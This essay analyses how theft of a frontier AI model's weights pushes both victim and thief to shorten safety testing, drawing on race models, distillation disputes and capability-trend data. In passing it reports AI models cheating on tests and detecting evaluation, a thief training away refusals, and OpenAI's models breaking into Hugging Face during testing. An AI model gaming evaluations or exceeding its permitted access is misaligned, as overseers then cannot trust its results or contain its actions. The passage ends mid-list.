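# Safety pressures on both sides after the theft of a frontier AI model

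## A stolen AI model and the two competitors it leaves behind

A large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is stored as a very big file of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting the weights a little at a time until its outputs improve. Anyone who has the file and enough computer chips can run the model. The owner keeps the original when the file is copied, so after a theft two competitors would have the same model. The victim is the developer that built it, or the state behind that developer. The thief is the rival developer or state that has the copy and the chips to run it.

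Both competitors would then have reasons to hurry, and safety testing is one of the easier things to cut. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) summarises warnings in leading developers' own documents that their models might soon aid sophisticated cyberattacks, enable amateurs to carry out bioterror attacks, or evade human control entirely. Helen Toner is the interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

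### What a copy of the weights provides

Nearly everything a developer spends on a model goes into producing its weights. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids that expense, along with the months of research and the need for a specialist team. According to RAND, a thief with the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, to have a working model. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the thief might infer the architecture from the weights. Getting the file out is harder. Toner estimates that the weights of a leading model fill several terabytes, which makes smuggling them out "non-trivial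 but possible".

The developer also cannot watch for misuse of the stolen copy or cut off the thief's access, as it can when customers use the model over the internet. The thief can then train away the refusals that the developer built into the model. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that Banerjee describes as hastily written, lists mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development among the uses of a model altered in this way.

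Banerjee thinks the most valuable model to steal is an unreleased one that speeds up AI research. He gives the hypothetical example of an internal model that makes a developer's researchers five times as productive. A thief that copied the model could use it for its own research and perhaps overtake the victim. The thief would probably gain less than the developer did, because AI research also requires chips for experiments and the thief may have fewer of them. But the scenario is realistic, since leading developers, as Toner notes, increasingly rely on their own models, some of them unreleased, to automate their work.

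Chips are the most obvious thing a thief does not get with the model file. US export controls cover some of the best AI chips, and even stolen chip designs are of limited use without access to leading-edge factories, most of which belong to Taiwan's TSMC. Running a model for a few hundred analysts takes far less hardware than serving it to the public, and Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model. The victim would have more chips and lower costs, and Banerjee assumes it would respond by releasing its best model.

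The thief does not get much of the staff's knowledge either. It can learn the architecture from the weights, but little about how the developer chose its data, in what order it trained the model or which ideas failed. If the developer trained the model on internal documents, though, the weights may contain some of its secrets, which the thief could try to extract by questioning the model. Banerjee also suspects that anyone able to reach the weights has probably taken many of the research secrets too. Even so, the victim keeps its staff, its chips and any successor it is training, while the thief has a copy of only one version of the model.

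### Distillation and stolen research secrets

Public argument about "stolen" AI is mostly about distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. This copies some of the other model's ability without taking its weights. Developers often distill their own models, as Google does to make its cheaper Gemini Flash models. Distillation becomes contentious when a competitor poses as an ordinary customer, sends a model millions of questions and trains a rival product on the answers. Toner cites a report in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, attributed over 16 million such interactions, through more than 24,000 accounts, to three Chinese companies.

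Toner stresses that distillation cannot copy a whole model. It supplies training data, and the company doing it still needs its own chips, staff and training process. Distillation also works only on models that customers can access. Thieves could still steal the weights of an unreleased model that a developer uses in its own research, and Banerjee thinks this kind of model is the most worth stealing.

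Research secrets, such as model designs, training recipes and practical know-how, are a separate target. Toner observes that a valuable secret may fit in a single sentence, which an employee can carry out of the company in their head. There are documented thefts of such secrets. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a US court found Linwei Ding guilty of taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips, in the first AI-related conviction under the Economic Espionage Act. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US developers.

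The US government's most detailed accusation is about distillation. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation published it in September 2026 as *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly sent requests through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. They advise US developers to look for suspicious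 patterns of use, share intelligence, and subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation.

The agencies write that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that this does not mean the government directed them, and reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the charges as an attack on China's AI development. China's Ministry of Commerce had already rejected the accusation against Moonshot in July, in a statement that CSET published as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued in the same statement that distillation is widespread in both countries. Derek Johnson, in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, added that the US developers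 face lawsuits for allegedly training on copyrighted work without permission.

How much Chinese developers owe to distillation is harder to determine. The agencies call it the core of the companies' development strategy. A November report by US congressional committee chairmen (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Toner testified in April that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese companies follow so closely, and warned against policy that overlooks their own innovation. The agencies had more evidence by September, but they infer distillation's importance largely from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which reflect effort rather than results. Their chronology for DeepSeek is also odd. They say the company distilled US models between late 2024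 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the US models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 itself came out in January 2025.

The dispute matters for weight theft because distillation already lets followers catch up cheaply. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that distillation enables foreign companies to release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If that is right, a thief gains less from taking the weights of a model already on sale. Banerjee similarly argues that stolen weights add little value when models whose weights anyone can download are only a couple of months behind the best.

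### Whether it has happened

As of early December 2026, no rival has been publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a leading developer's model. But RAND reports that a model among the best of its day has leaked irretrievably at least once and perhaps twice, citing a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Those models became publicly available, which is different from a single competitor holding a secret copy.

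Silence is weak evidence that no theft has taken place. A state that had stolen a model would have diplomatic reasons to hide the theft. It would also have reason to keep the model off the public internet, because a developer can train a model to give a hidden response to a secret phrase and then use the phrase to recognise a copy.

The defences look weak. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that security reviews place both companies at or below level 3 of RAND's five levels of protection for model weights. Level 3 should stop criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the story, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security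 Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). But Anthropic had conceded much of the point in August, when it said in a risk report that its safeguards do not cover state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer meets that standard. In September, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to help them reach OpenAI's private code during security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Although they reached code rather than model weights, the episode suggests gaps in OpenAI's security.

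Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official whom Mehta quotes, says better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can see, all of which could slow a developer's work. A company in a close race therefore has a reason to delay measures that would prevent a theft.

### Leads, safety margins and the race to the bottom

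A lead is the number of months the follower would need to build a model as capable as the leader's current best, regardless of either company's sales or chip stocks. Stealing that model could erase most of the lead as soon as the thief has the copy running, although the victim's other advantages may let it regain a lead.

The safety margin is the time, computing power and caution that a developer puts into testing and fixing a model beyond what it takes to make the model work. It includes weeks of trying to provoke dangerous behaviour and the willingness to hold a model back when the results are bad. Deployment means putting a model to real use, publicly or not. A government that plans cyber operations with a model has deployed it, and so has a developer that uses an unreleased model for its own research, though outsiders may see neither use.

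Competitors are in a race to the bottom when each lowers a standard because the others may lower theirs. Suppose developer A finishes building a model in January and developer B finishes an equal one in March. Both plan six months of testing, so A would deploy in July and B in September. A then worries that B will test for only two months and deploy first, in May, so A cuts its own testing to two months and deploys in March. B reasons the same way and deploys in May. A is still two months ahead, but both models were deployed with four months less testing.

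Neither developer in this example is reckless, and both would have preferred that they each test for the full six months. Neither can bring that about alone, because a developer that tests for six months while the other tests for less will fall behind. The pressure to shorten testing depends on how much a developer would lose by deploying second. If A could accept deploying after B, or feared an accident with its own model more than it feared B, it would have no reason to shorten its testing.

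A theft puts pressure on the victim by removing the lead that gave it time for safety testing. A developer eight months ahead can test for three months and still deploy first. Once a rival holds an equal model, every month of testing gives that rival another month to use the model freely or improve on it. The victim can shorten its test schedule much faster than it can build new data centres.

The thief faces use-it-or-lose-it pressure, because its copy loses value each month as the victim and others build better models. The thief may also know the model less well than its developers do. It has the weights, but perhaps not the victim's test results or list of known faults, and it is reluctant to spend time finding those faults again.

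Each side might hold back if it could count on the other to do the same. A developer could promise in advance to keep its testing schedule whatever its rival does, or the two could agree to limits and find ways to check each other's compliance. Either could also threaten the other or offer something in exchange. Any such commitment would have to hold when breaking it is most tempting, even though one side has just stolen from the other. It is unclear whether one could hold well enough to keep the safety margins in place.

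## How a lost lead pushes the victim to shorten safety testing

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can use some of its lead to test its model, fix faults or tighten security. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic used part of its lead this way in November 2026, putting off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment (how closely the model's behavior matches human values and intentions). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the delay substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead and an eighth of a twelve-month one.

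In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that extra time is more useful now than it was in 2023, when campaigners proposed a pause. He says models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so safety researchers would have had little to study, whereas today's models give them plenty. He believes that if developers had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and used it for alignment work, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

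A scenario from an online discussion of model theft shows how much time for safety work a theft could take away. Company X has a model that can automate about 90% of the work of AI research. At full speed, X would need four months to train a significantly better model and another four to train a superintelligent one, meaning one far more capable than any human. Its rival, company Y, has a fifth of X's computing power. Without stealing X's model, Y would take about 18 months to build one equal to it, and X is fairly confident that Y would need at least 12. X thinks Y might then reach superintelligence in as little as five more months. X can therefore count on 17 months before Y reaches superintelligence. Since X needs only eight months to get there itself, it has nine left for testing, alignment research or talks with Y.

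Then Y steals the model and X finds out. Y no longer needs 12 months to build an equal model, so X can count on only five months. X is now three months short before it has done any safety work. Neither company can check how much the other spends on safety, so a promise from Y to go slowly would not help much.

These figures are one participant's guesses, and the ranges are wide. X expects each of its two steps to take 2 to 8 months and each of Y's to take 5 to 80, with a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside the range. The scenario also seems to count only one of Y's two steps in the five months. If it counted both, Y would need at least ten months, and X would have two months to spare after the theft.

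The shortfall also depends on X planning for Y's fastest plausible progress. In the central estimate, Y takes five times as long as X to complete each step, or 40 months for both steps, which leaves X with 32 months to spare after the theft. This probably overstates X's margin, because research speed does not rise in proportion to computing power. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading US developer with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. By the same rule, Y would take about nine months to complete each step, and X would have ten months to spare.

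| How X estimates Y's progress | X's spare months without a theft | X's spare months after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest plausible, as the scenario counts it | 9 | −3 |
| Fastest plausible, with both of Y's steps counted | 14 | 2 |
| Central estimate, Y five times slower than X | 50 | 32 |
| Central estimate, Y about 2.2 times slower than X | 28 | 10 |

By every estimate, the theft shortens X's lead by 12 to 18 months, the time Y would have needed to build an equal model. X has to cut safety work only if it had planned to use more time than the theft leaves. On either central estimate, it could keep a six-month testing programme. Its managers might still cut the programme if they could not accept the risk that the pessimistic estimates were right. This is most likely if X and Y are countries, each afraid that the other would use superintelligence to undermine its nuclear deterrent or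 overthrow its government. A company would have less to fear from losing to a commercial rival.

### How much safety a lead can support

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety a leader chooses, depending on the size of its lead and how much each side minds losing. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

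If the winning team succeeds, it gets 1 and the losers get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of e = 0.4, which means that a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader's is higher by Δ. The leader chooses a safety level s. The follower can overtake only by taking fewer precautions, and it has to make up the whole gap in capability, so its own safety must be below s − Δ. If it goes just below that level it wins, and its expected payoff is about s − Δ. If it stays behind, its payoff is (1 − e)s, which is the chance that the leader's project succeeds multiplied by what that success is worth to the follower. Overtaking pays when

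s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake, so it sets its safety at Δ/e, capped at 1.

If e = 0.5 and the lead is 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. If a theft then cut the lead to 0.1 and the leader kept its safety at 0.6, the follower would get almost 0.5 by overtaking and only 0.3 by staying behind. The follower would therefore cut its precautions, the leader would cut in reply, and they would continue until the leader's safety reached 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80%. The leader's expected payoff would fall from 0.6 to 0.2 and the follower's from 0.3 to 0.1, so a thief that narrows the gap without closing it ends up worse off than if it had stolen nothing.

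With enmity e = 0.5, any lead of 0.5 or more allows complete safety, so a theft that cut a lead from 0.9 to 0.6 would not reduce the leader's safety level. The derivation depends on the follower's enmity, because the follower's temptation to overtake limits how safe the leader can be. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same e, but their reasoning suggests that a victim should pay close attention to how badly the thief wants to win. If relations soured after the theft and e rose to 0.8, a lead of 0.1 would support a safety level of only 0.125.

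Teams' knowledge of each other's capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With two teams, an enmity of e = 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, their formulas give an average chance of disaster of 50% when no capabilities are known and 67% when all are public. A theft that both sides know about moves them towards the public case, since the thief can test the victim's model and the victim knows what the thief has.

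These percentages are not forecasts. The modelled race ends once, with one winner, but Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the US and China, points out that real competition has no clear finish. The formula also treats capability as a single number. Bova and colleagues explain that this number covers talent, money and other resources, most of which a thief does not get by stealing a file of weights. Under the formula, a theft that reduced Δ to zero would make disaster certain, but a victim that keeps its chips and staff still has some lead as the formula defines it.

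Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner's safety counts, so a losing team's carelessness harms nobody. This makes their race safer than the situation after a theft, when two organisations could be running the same model and an accident with either copy could be a disaster. The victim's testing would do little to prevent an accident with the thief's copy.

In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a large enough disaster makes both sides careful. Enmity measures the harm of losing relative to the harm of a disaster, so if the disaster becomes twice as bad, enmity halves and the leader's safety doubles, up to the maximum of 1. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion with a different mathematical model, in which the competitors deploy early however large the catastrophe they share. Waiting normally becomes more valuable as mistakes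 become more harmful, but the fear of coming second reduces that value. A victim that is sure the thief will deploy the same untested model anyway has less reason to hold back its own, because restraint would do less to lower the overall risk.

### What a developer can cut

The most obvious way for the victim to save time is to shorten evaluation, the weeks of testing and repair before a release. Some of this work goes faster with more chips, because a developer can run many automated tests at once. But people still have to read and interpret the results, and retest after each repair.

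Outside testing is easier to cut, because companies give independent evaluators access to unreleased models voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". An evaluator who gets three days instead of three weeks has little power to object.

A developer can also skip a staged release, in which a small group gets the model before everyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, to selected partners only. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A staged release gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers get the same tool. If a hostile state has already stolen the model, the delay protects nobody from that state, though it still keeps the model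 from criminals. The theft therefore removes part of the reason for a staged release and makes the delay a greater competitive disadvantage.

Limits on internal use restrict what a developer does with a model before outsiders see it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. In the scenario of companies X and Y, waiting the full 60 to 90 days between X's two steps would add two to three months to an eight-month schedule.

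A victim would probably be most tempted to cut its limits on internal use, such as the wait for safety tests before its researchers can use a new model. Using its best model for research is one of the fastest ways to regain a lead, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that the developer had skipped the wait. But a model can do harm before it is released. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that external deployment is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could cause damage during training or internal tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing.

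Managers can also move staff and computing power away from safety work. According to Nolan, Anthropic has transferred dozens of technical staff from the teams that build its models to alignment, security and monitoring, and is transferring more than 100 others. After a theft, managers could send the alignment researchers back without changing the published test schedule. A public safety pledge might forbid some of these cuts, unless it had a clause letting the developer relax it in response to what rivals do.

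### DeepSeek and the shortening of tests

The closest real parallel to a developer reacting to a theft involves distillation. In January 2025, DeepSeek's cheap and capable R1 model unsettled markets. On January 28, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that R1 was impressive for its price, that having a new competitor was invigorating, and that "we will pull up some releases". Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025) reproduced the post, and Silicon UK's *OpenAI’s Altman Promises ‘Much Better’ Models After DeepSeek Reveal* took the post to mean that OpenAI would release some models sooner.

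A day later, Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) reported that OpenAI had told the Financial Times it had seen evidence of distillation. OpenAI was more cautious in its statement in Bass and Ghaffary (2025), *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data*, saying it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek might have distilled its models. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI claims DeepSeek used its model to train cheaper alternative* noted that OpenAI had provided no proof. The article also cited a report that Microsoft's security researchers had detected large amounts of data leaving through OpenAI developer accounts in late 2024 and believed the accounts were linked to DeepSeek.

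Altman announced that OpenAI would release some products earlier, but he gave competition as the reason, and his post came a day before the allegation that a rival had copied OpenAI's work appeared in the press. OpenAI may already have suspected the copying, but the post does not mention it. It is also unclear whether any release date moved. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* suggested that Altman might have meant o3, which OpenAI had already unveiled. A company can also bring a release forward without testing less, for example by dropping a feature or finishing its marketing sooner.

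Direct reports of shorter testing came in April 2025. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised a Financial Times report that OpenAI had once allowed months for safety tests and now allowed days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testing time had fallen from six months for GPT-4 in 2023 to sometimes less than a week for newer models. One tester called the change reckless. City AM attributed the hurry to competition from Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and nobody had accused any of them of stealing OpenAI's weights.

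By July 2026, evaluators were making similar complaints about the wider industry. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some said they had far less time to study models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with capped usage, so they could not run large tests in the time available.

They also gave reasons other than competition for the pressure on testing. Bigger tests need more computing power, and some now cost too much to run. Models also cheat on tests more often and increasingly detect when they are being tested. One evaluation company wanted to build a harder test of hacking ability, but doing so responsibly would have required buying information about unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

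The press reports make it more credible that a leading developer will shorten its tests when it feels that rivals are close, and a theft would bring a rival closer. But none of this proves that theft causes developers to cut safety testing. Test times fell during a period with no publicly confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights, so at least some of the shortening had other causes. The best evidence would be testing records from before and after a developer learned of a theft, while its other competitors stayed much the same. No such case is public. Behavioural experiments can isolate the effect of a lost lead more cleanly, though in artificial settings.

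### Whether a leader spends its lead on safety

Anthropic has used the same reasoning to argue for a longer American lead. In May 2026 it said that if Chinese developers caught up, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments might avoid regulating for fear of falling behind. It estimated that US models were at least several months ahead. It thought tighter export controls on chips and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argued that this would give democracies time to set rules for the most capable models and put them in a stronger position to discuss safety with China.

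In July, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic was urging tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Anthropic would gain commercially from measures that held back its foreign competitors, but its argument agrees with the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a larger lead lets the leader take more safety precautions.

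The formula, however, describes a leader that takes every precaution its lead allows, whereas a real developer might use its lead to win customers or get further ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and objects to leaving the industry to regulate itself. Nolan describes critics who go further. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, some because they think it has pushed the industry closer to letting AI build its own successors.

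Amodei concedes part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that a leading company has more influence over others' safety practices but that being ahead also accelerates the field. METR's findings suggest that the acceleration is large. According to ABC News, METR's researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they believed that much of the increase came from AI's help.

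Trying to build a long lead can also make a country give up safety before it has the lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing as involving a willingness to give up some safety for competitive advantage, and argues that it makes rivals more likely to race too. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. On this view, a country could cut back on safety for two years to gain a 24-month lead and find that its rival had done the same.

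Anthropic's November delay is some evidence that a leader will give up time for safety. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, though that is his own account. The delay may not have cost Anthropic much, since its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement and investors did not seem to punish it for slowing down. A six-week delay is also weak evidence of what a company would do with a two-year lead. A theft does the most damage to testing at a developer that had planned to spend much of its lead on safety, and takes no safety work away from one that would have spent none.

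Parrack doubts that a lead of a few months matters as much as chips. He estimates that the US has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and argues that it can deliberately run research below maximum speed, which he calls pacing. Other things being equal, a US developer with 3.5 times its rival's computing power could match the rival's research using less than a third of its own computing power, and use much of the rest for safety. It could also regain some of its lead after a theft. If both sides started with the same model and the US developer worked 1.9 times as fast, in six months it would do work that would take the rival more than 11 months, giving it a lead of about five months.

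Cutting tests may not save time. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have cost OpenAI weeks to months, and suggests that a steadier pace could match or beat a sprint. This is a good reason for a victim to keep testing, but managers may not take it seriously in the weeks after a theft, because testing is certain to take time and the accident it might prevent may never happen. Having more chips also only partly makes up for having fewer months. Chips let a developer run more experiments at once, but they cannot speed up a negotiation with the thief or show how a model behaves over a long period of use.

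### Theft, lockdown and sprint

A victim might stop work on new models at first, because it would have to find out how the thief got in and protect its next model from the same kind of theft. Safety researchers could use that pause. On this argument, weak security has one advantage, which is that it forces a developer to slow down when the danger becomes obvious.

A reply in the same online discussion describes what might happen next. A developer builds a model, mainly for commercial reasons, that makes AI research ten times as fast, but its security is weak and China steals the model almost immediately. The US government then tightens the developer's security, so later models are much harder to steal. But China's research is now much faster too, so the US government rushes to build models far more capable than humans to stay ahead.

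Lockdown protects the next model but does not recover the stolen one, and the thief can keep working in the meantime. In the X and Y scenario, two months spent on security would increase X's shortfall from three months to five. X's managers would then look for ways to make up the time, and cutting the test schedule would be one of the easiest. The security pause might also come too early, since safety researchers would learn more from a pause when they had a more advanced model to study. Amodei similarly thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little.

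The lockdown could itself reduce outside testing. Every independent evaluator with access to an unreleased model is another person who could leak or steal it, and a government that has just taken over security may want as few people as possible to have access. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. They might keep that access after a theft if they already had security clearances, but arranging clearances during the emergency would cause the developer further delay.

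All of this is easier to do before a theft. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to "improve the security guarding its model weights" as well as alignment, and reports that no specific incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic therefore still had its lead when it chose to delay by six weeks, whereas the same delay after a theft would reduce whatever lead remained.

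The sprint is a conjecture, and a government might behave differently. If it had a large enough advantage in chips and believed that the thief was still well behind, it could take the time to secure the developer and keep testing. But it would have to judge the thief's progress soon after discovering how badly it had underestimated the thief's access to the developer's systems, and officials may then prefer to assume the worst.

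## How an ageing stolen model pushes the thief to deploy early

The thief is also under time pressure. A model that can find software flaws on the day of the theft can still find them two years later, but by then it will have lost its advantage to newer models. The faster that advantage shrinks, the more the thief loses by testing the model for months before using it.

### How fast a stolen model dates

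One measure of a model's ability is the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in hours of work for a human expert, at which a model should succeed half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

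If the trend holds, there will be about 3.3 such doublings in a year, so the best models a year after a theft will complete tasks about ten times as long as the stolen model can. The factor would be about 1.8 after three months and 3.8 after seven. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. A year after stealing one today, a thief would face rivals whose models could do 270-hour tasks, or nearly seven working weeks.

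The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change to METR's latest figure would put the frontier between 8 and 13 times the stolen model's horizon after a year. The horizons themselves are less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That matters less to the thief, since such an error would shift the horizons of the stolen model and its successors together.

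A more serious objection is that these tasks may be a poor guide to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If Naam is right, a stolen model would become outdated more slowly in everyday use than METR's trend suggests.

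A tenfold gap in horizons also does not make the older model a tenth as useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines many tests into one index. The best models have gained a steady 14 points a year on this index since September 2024. Epoch AI likens a gap of 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a stolen model would fall just under two such steps behind in a year. Many commercial customers would switch to the better model, but an intelligence agency that used the stolen one to translate intercepted messages might hardly notice the difference.

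The pace of improvement could also increase. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

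### How much of the useful time testing takes

The stolen model stops giving the thief a technical advantage once the thief could have built an equal model itself. The gap between Chinese and American developers gives a rough idea of how long that would take. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

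Suppose a Chinese developer steals the best American model on the day of its release, and would otherwise have matched it in seven months. Testing the copy for three months before deploying it then uses up 43% of the time in which the theft gives an advantage. The loss is greater if the early months are worth more. If the copy's monthly value falls in a straight line to zero over the seven months, the thief loses 67% of the total value by waiting three months.

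| Time the thief would need to match the model | Share of the useful time taken by three months of testing | Share of total value lost if monthly value falls steadily to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 75% | 94% |
| 7 months | 43% | 67% |
| 14 months | 21% | 38% |

Most recent estimates of the gap are at the short end. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best models with downloadable weights had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. This figure compares open models with closed ones, though the strongest open models are Chinese. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that the Chinese model had matched a closed American one within 93 days. If the gap is 93 days, a three-month test would end just as the stolen copy lost its advantage.

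The size of the gap depends on how it is measured, however. Kimi K3.1 Pro still trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index. Caixin Global (2026) cited a Stanford report that put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, but a percentage gap in scores does not show how many months of work would close it.

The measured lag may also be shorter than the time the thief would need to catch up on its own. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates homegrown Chinese capability from capability that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. A victim that blocked those routes after a theft would slow the thief's own work, so the copy would stay useful for longer. Stealing a model three months before its release would also extend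 the seven-month window to ten, and three months of testing would then use 30% of it.

A shorter window reduces the benefit of testing because the tests take just as long and leave the thief less time to use the safer model. Suppose that an untested model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in each month of use, and that three months of testing would halve that risk. With a 14-month window, testing first lowers the total chance of disaster from about 25% to 10%. With a seven-month window, it lowers the chance from about 13% to 4%. A thief who would give up three months of use only to avoid at least ten percentage points of risk would test with the 14-month window but not with the seven-month one. These risk figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any steady hazard that testing reduces.

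### A formula for when to use an asset that may not last

Axelrod and Iliev (2014) studied a similar choice in *Timing of cyber conflict*. An attacker can break into an enemy's computers through flaws the enemy has not noticed. Using the flaws may reveal them, but if the attacker waits, the enemy may fix them first. The attacker knows what it would gain by attacking today, but only the odds of larger or smaller gains later.

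The formula has five quantities:

- s, the stakes, is what the attacker would gain by using the asset now.
- P, persistence, is the chance that the asset will still work next year if the attacker does not use it.
- S, stealth, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker does use it.
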